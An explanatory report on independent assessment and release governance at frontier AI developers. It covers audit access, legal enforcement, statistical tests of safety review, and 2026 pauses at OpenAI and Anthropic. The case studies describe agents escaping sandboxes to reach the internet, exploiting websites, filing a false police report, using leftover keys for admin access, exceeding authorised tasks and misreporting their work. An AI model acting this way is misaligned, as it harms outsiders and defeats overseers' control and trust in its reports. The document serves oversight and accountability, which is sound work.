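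METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the project's design and smaller judgements along the way. It gave participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without public notice, and it objected only to the more questionable redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by what it published. Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but together they make the report somewhat kinder to the companies than it might have been if nobody could deny METR access.

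A company could reduce this pressure by granting access for a fixed period, such as two years, and letting only the board's safety committee end it early, provided the committee publishes its reasons. An angry executive then couldn't cut off an assessor's access, but the assessor might still worry about losing the next agreement. Only having an outside body choose the assessor can remove that worry.

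An insurer could be such a body, since it would have to pay if a model caused a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers audited their customers' risk management and paid for safety research. In other cases, insurers cut prices to win customers and encouraged them to comply superficially or hide information. Trout argues that insurers could make AI development safer, but only if a law required developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research.

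### Four levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" can describe anything from a day of testing to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues set this as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could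 rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to approach the second level, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. OpenAI's agreements look closer to the first, since each covers a separate agreed question. Neither company's assessors could rule out deception, because assessors can't ask for documents they don't know exist.

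Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the assessors judged the monitoring system as it stood up to and including 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system then, and by October it had changed, so the report is a poor guide to how safe OpenAI's monitoring is now.

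The proposal would also give the full, unredacted report to the directors. This would cost a company almost nothing and make the directors rely less on what executives tell them. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. A new body would supervise the auditors, much as an American board has supervised company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

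Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit if companies had to commission more audits. These contributors also know better than most people what companies refuse to show outsiders. The proposal is based largely on experience in other industries, and it is too early to have evidence that such audits prevent accidents at AI companies.

### What the law can compel

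Unlike a voluntary assessor, an authority with legal powers can require a company to give it access. How much that helps depends on whether the authority finds out that a review was skipped and what it is allowed to do about it.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer skipped a review promised in its framework, the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, and the sum is tiny for the largest companies. The act doesn't require an outside audit, so the Attorney General would probably have to learn about the skipped review from an employee, a journalist or the company's own reports.

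The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to get the act enforced in February 2026, soon after OpenAI released its coding model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and it considered the framework's wording ambiguous. It is unclear whether the complaint led to anything. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from vague wording, so a framework should state what triggers each requirement clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether it applies.

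When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI had created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and had engaged in "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order safe testing and development and make the company pay for its violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem he said every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).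 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit also suggests that legal power doesn't quickly produce access. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent back "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported that, according to his office, OpenAI had also admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hadn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. This is the state's side of the dispute, and Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to. A company that expects a lawsuit will also let its lawyers decide what to hand over. Still, METR's staff at Anthropic probably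 see more in a week than the state says it got from OpenAI in nearly two months. A judge can eventually order OpenAI to produce the documents, but that would happen long after the launch they concern.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should make skipped reviews less likely to go unnoticed. An auditor could compare a developer's releases with its approvals and report any release that wasn't approved, and the state could then act. But if audits are annual, a review skipped in March might not be discovered until the following winter.

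The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a skipped review broke a provider's duties under the AI Act, the Commission could investigate and act without first suing. Its powers are less certain over a model that an American company uses only internally.

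The EU's code of practice also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term. A company and an assessor could therefore disagree about whether an approved list of staff is appropriate. They propose a classification of the types and levels of access, which would at least give both sides a shared definition of what they are discussing.

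Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which commits them to independent assessments. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody could use it to sue a company for skipping a review. The president could complain publicly, and the company's directors could intervene if they knew about it. The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November programme supported its commitments under the accord.

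A public promise can also have legal consequences, even though the accord itself has none. California's suit treats OpenAI's assurances about safe testing as deceptive. On the same theory, a state might sue a company that advertised independent assessments and then quietly dropped them. Reuters reports that some members of Congress want to require independent security audits for the most powerful models. Those audits would catch a skipped review only if they covered the company's release decisions as well as the security of its models.

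## Testing whether the safety team can change a decision

Someone auditing release decisions with access to the company's records, such as a director, an outside assessor or a new head of safety, can learn a lot in one quarter about whether the safety function works or only looks complete on paper. They can trace live changes back to their reviews, read what the reviews decided, plant faults to see who catches them, and send a concern through the reporting channel. The figures in these four tests are invented to show the arithmetic.

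### Tracing live changes back to their reviews

As with the inventory of release routes, the investigator should start from the server logs. She lists all the changes released in the past three months, picks 60 at random and looks for the review of each one. A review counts only if it covered the exact version that went live and ended before the first user got it.

Even if all 60 sampled changes pass, some changes outside the sample may have skipped review. If 5 per cent of all changes had skipped it, a random sample of 60 would have only a 4.6 per cent chance of including none of them, so she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 5 per cent. At a company that ships 800 changes a month, that could still mean 40 unreviewed changes a month. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so she would need to check 300 changes without finding a miss to bring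 it down to 1 per cent.

A sample of all changes may also contain few that matter. If 2 per cent of changes touch a filter, a permission or a model's instructions, a sample of 60 will include about one. It is better to draw all 60 from these risky changes, and to check every public launch and every partner's version, since there are few of those. If she finds a missed review, she should find out how it was missed, because other people can probably avoid review the same way.

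A product team can pass this test by backdating an approval, putting forty changes under one signature, or leaving a whole route out of the logs. The investigator should therefore choose the sample herself, take dates from the approval system instead of a document, and compare the logs with the company's bills for computing power. She should also ask a few reviewers what they checked, because the test would count a signature even if nobody had read the form.

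### Reading the decision record

The investigator then reads the last 30 reviews. If none of them blocked a launch, the team's true block rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 10 per cent, because a team that blocks one launch in ten would go 30 reviews without a block about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). The team may be weak, or engineers may have fixed problems early. Counting the delays and conditions placed on launches helps to tell these apart.

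| Strongest effect of the review | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the launch | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed the launch | 0 | 4 |
| Attached a condition without a delay | 2 | 9 |
| Changed nothing | 28 | 17 |

Neither company blocked a launch, but reviews changed 13 of 30 launches at Company B (43 per cent) and only 2 at Company A (7 per cent). Company A's rate may be low because its engineers repair faults early, expecting the safety team to find them. If so, some of their work tickets from the weeks before each review should mention a safety test as the reason for a repair. If no such tickets turn up, this explanation becomes hard to believe.

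Conditions vary in value. Removing a payment tool requires the product team to give something up, while adding a sentence to a help page requires almost nothing. The investigator should pick ten conditions and check in the live product whether anyone met them. She should also read the reasons for approval, because the same paragraph in 28 approvals means that somebody has been copying it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who use AI systems in high-stakes work justify their decisions in their own words, and release reviewers could do the same.

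A safety team that wants to look powerful can attach a trivial condition to every launch. A product manager can call an engineering delay a safety delay, or submit a feature nobody wanted so the team has something to block. Comparing each decision with the project plan written before the review will expose most of this.

### Planting known faults

The decision record can't show what the reviewers missed, so the investigator plants faults in changes that go to review. One change might turn off a safety filter, another might give a model permission to send money, and a third might move a failed test result to an appendix. A software lock has to keep these changes from reaching users, and neither the product team nor the safety team can have control of it. A director should hold the full list of planted faults in case something goes wrong.

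If the reviewers catch 12 of 20 faults, their catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few faults the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 81 per cent. A team that really catches 36 per cent of faults would catch 12 or more out of 20 about once in 40 attempts, and a team that really catches 81 per cent would catch 12 or fewer about as rarely, so the result can't show whether the team is poor or fairly good. Planting 80 faults would halve the width of the interval. The eight misses are already useful, though, because if six of them involved permissions, the company knows what to repair.

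The investigator should also count how often managers stopped the launch after the safety team caught a fault. If they did so for only nine of the 12 faults caught, the company would have kept nine of all 20 faults, or 45 per cent, away from users. Unlike the 60 per cent detection rate, this figure measures whether the team can change a decision as well as notice a problem.

AI developers already set traps of this kind for their models. OpenAI built a test in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Anthropic added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, after admitting that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as that in its 2026 incidents. A company can likewise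 use its own past incidents to test its reviewers.

The easiest way to game this test is to plant obvious faults. Staff may also hear about the test and read more carefully that month. Someone outside both teams should choose the faults and spread them over the quarter. At six hours per review, 20 faults would take 120 reviewer hours, which is most of a week for a team of five. The company should tell reviewers in advance that it sometimes runs such tests, and should not use the results in anyone's appraisal.

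### Sending a test concern

For the last test, an employee volunteers to report a real but minor fault that the investigator has already confirmed, so nobody has to lie. The directors' safety committee gives her a letter protecting her from any consequences. Suppose she gets an automatic receipt on the first working day, hears from an assessor on the sixth and receives a written answer on the fourteenth. If the limit is ten working days, the answer is four days late, and if the product launched on the twelfth, the company launched it before answering her safety concern.

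Sending four reports a year shows how long answers usually take better than sending one. The reports should come from people of different standing, such as a senior researcher, a new engineer and a data rater employed by a contractor. If the researcher gets an answer in two days and the rater waits thirty days, the speed of the channel depends on whom people know.

A company can make its response time look better by replying quickly with an empty answer. The investigator should count only an answer that addresses the fault, and she should check the system's access logs to see whether anyone looked into the fault. The people who run the channel may also recognise a test, so she should compare the result with the dates on ten real reports, with the names removed.

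### OpenAI's pause in August

Outsiders can't run these tests on a developer without its permission. But when a developer announces that it has stopped work, outsiders can ask who decided, on what evidence, whether anyone had already been harmed, what the developer gave up by stopping, and when work resumed.

OpenAI's August slowdown combined two decisions. The first was a response to the Hugging Face incident, after another company had already been harmed. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided job by job what could resume. The second was to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

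OpenAI also slowed Astra, though no outsider had reported harm from it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would hold back development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The company said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and told the White House it planned to delay the release.

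In its posts, OpenAI says only that "we" paused the work, without saying what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the directors were involved. The framework leaves such decisions to the leadership, so senior executives probably made this one.

OpenAI has given only a partial account of the cost. In its first statement on the July incident, it said that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the delay to research probably cost more, though OpenAI did not estimate that amount.

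Work resumed in stages. Around the time of the announcement, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," according to Forkast. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, and said it had put new safety and security requirements in place. An investigator would want to know when OpenAI wrote those requirements, because a company can write them to fit safeguards it has already finished.

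### The pause in September

The September pause followed a near miss. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September an agent in training showed that the first assumption was wrong. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and when its search tool failed, it found an opening in the system that translates website names into addresses. It used this opening to ask an outside chatbot for the capital of France, got the right answer and sent 18 more questions.

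The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, so the second assumption held. But the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts applied, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. A planted fault could have exposed this weakness earlier if someone had timed the stop as well as the alert.

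OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. That was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI did not say how far the training had progressed.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found weaknesses beyond the original gap, including unknown software flaws, that let them escape and reach the live internet. The article also reports that OpenAI said none of the routes was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors, which does not rule out a hidden route that is difficult to use.

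Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI counts the 11 days from the day of the incident, but it decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

### The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The newspaper noted that the original report did not name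 them.

Here OpenAI acted before any customer had the model. It gave up a launch it could have promoted at its developer conference the next day, as well as some performance. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that GPT‑6.1 was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work.

Jain's public explanation doesn't establish whether the safety team made the decision, recommended it or only carried it out. The faults were also bad for business, since a customer who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet doesn't want it to use an unauthorised outside service and then misreport what it did. The product team may have wanted to hold the model back too, which makes the case weaker evidence that safety staff can win an argument against a commercial interest.

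The replacement for GPT‑6.1 raises another doubt because it has a fault resembling one of those for which OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT‑6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT‑6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT‑6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

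GPT‑6.2 may have had a much milder version of the fault, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard after two months without a new flagship. Publishing both models' scores on the two unnamed evaluations, along with the limit and the date it was set, would largely settle which explanation is right. The safety function clearly did affect GPT‑6.2 in one way, since Infobae reported that tighter restrictions had made it less useful than GPT‑6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

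### Anthropic's paused tests and training

Anthropic's summer pauses followed harm to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the three incidents it disclosed in July, and had briefly stopped its own evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The reports attribute these decisions to the company without naming a person or committee.

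Anthropic found the evidence by searching its own test records. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute had found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Unauthorised actions in 8 per cent of runs are much easier for a reviewer to find than Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs.

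Before restarting its own cyber tests, Anthropic added monitoring software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also put a modified version into the training environments, designed to avoid teaching the model to evade monitoring. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but Anthropic kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them by hand or deploy a newer version of the software. This is a good sign, because a company that cared only about the schedule would probably have restarted everything at once.

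It is less clear when outside testing resumed. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, a Reuters report, said it had resumed by 31 August, while Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic's post did not specify when the pause would end. How much Anthropic gave up by pausing is also unclear. Several reports mentioned the pauses alongside Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but Gizmodo reported that the reassignment had begun in early April, so the July incidents can't have caused it.

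In October Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the company's review of past activity had found that agents had exploited websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. Some or all of this may have happened before the August repairs, so it doesn't prove that the repairs failed. Anthropic set no end date and said it would restore access once it was confident it could control and track its agents.

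### Did the safety function work?

The timing of the stops gives some evidence for both readings.

| Stop | What prompted it | Known harm to outsiders beforehand | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | After two weeks, and on 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, August | Early evidence of Critical hacking ability | None reported from Astra | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
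| OpenAI's wider pause, September | An agent's contact with an outside chatbot | None reported | 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra, September | Two worse safety results | None reported | Never released |
| Anthropic's outside cyber tests, summer | Entry into three organisations' systems | Yes | Probably by 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training, summer | The same incidents | Yes | Mostly by 31 August |
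| Anthropic's internet access for agent tests, October | Misuse of websites and a false police report | Yes | No date announced |

RedState, an American opinion site, took the shelving of GPT‑6.1 as a success for internal safety checks, writing that OpenAI "left a product on the table". The slowdown of Astra also supports this reading, because OpenAI had a written threshold, found evidence that a model might cross it and delayed the model. Anthropic's best example came around early April, before the known incidents, when, according to Gizmodo, the company said it would not publicly release its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns.

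The other reading is that public incidents brought about stops that the safety function could not. All of OpenAI's stops in the table came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. In June, when the public knew nothing, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of those incidents may have been minor, but if most of them happened before July, they did not lead to a stop on this scale at the time.

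Publicity was probably not the only reason for OpenAI's change. Axios reported that the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra used signing keys that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator login. Executives who had dismissed a warning about monitoring in the spring would have found this hard to ignore even without press coverage.

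The second reading better fits OpenAI's August training pause, but the evidence on its later stops is mixed. OpenAI's safety team had thresholds, tests and some monitors ready, but it seems executives would not accept a long delay until a serious incident happened. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is better evidence of restraint without an incident, though the company's audits missed the behaviour that led to its summer pauses.

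An investigator inside OpenAI could test this with the decision record by comparing the 30 reviews before July 2026 with the 30 after it. If the reviews changed 3 launches in the earlier group and 13 in the later one, the incidents probably gave the safety team influence it had lacked. If they changed 12 instead of 3 in the earlier group, the team already had influence, and the problem in July was mainly that nobody had applied the same checks to internal tests. She should repeat the comparison a year later, because influence that comes from a scandal may fade once attention moves elsewhere.

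### A checklist of records to ask for

A company may have a good explanation for any one of the worrying answers below, so each is a reason to ask more questions. If the company can't hand over a record for security reasons, it can let the investigator read the record on its premises.

| Record to ask for | Answers that should worry the asker |
|---|---|
| Every model version that answered requests last month, with its approval | A list of public launches only, or approvals dated after first use |
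| The last 30 reviews, with the version submitted and the version released | No blocks, delays or conditions, and no sign of earlier repairs |
| The planned and actual dates of the last ten launches, with the date reviewers got each final version | Late handovers, but no launch moved |
| Every override and exemption in the past year, with reasons | "We agreed it verbally," or reasons that mention only the schedule |
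| The limits for the latest model's tests, with its scores | Limits dated after the results, or a limit that moves with each model |
| The last three stops, with the names of those who ordered each stop and approved each restart | Nobody can name them, or every stop followed outside publicity |
| The time from alert to stop for the last ten severe alerts | Figures for detection only |
| All training runs and tests without monitoring, with the person who approved each exception | "There are none," without a log to prove it |
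| The results of the last planted-fault test | Nobody has tried one, or reviewers caught everything in a week they knew about |
| The last ten reports from staff and contractors, with the dates of receipt, answer and launch | No reports at all, or answers that arrived after the launch |
| The name of the employee responsible for each outside testing contract | The company and the contractor each name the other |
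| Everything outside assessors asked for and did not get | A list of what they did get |
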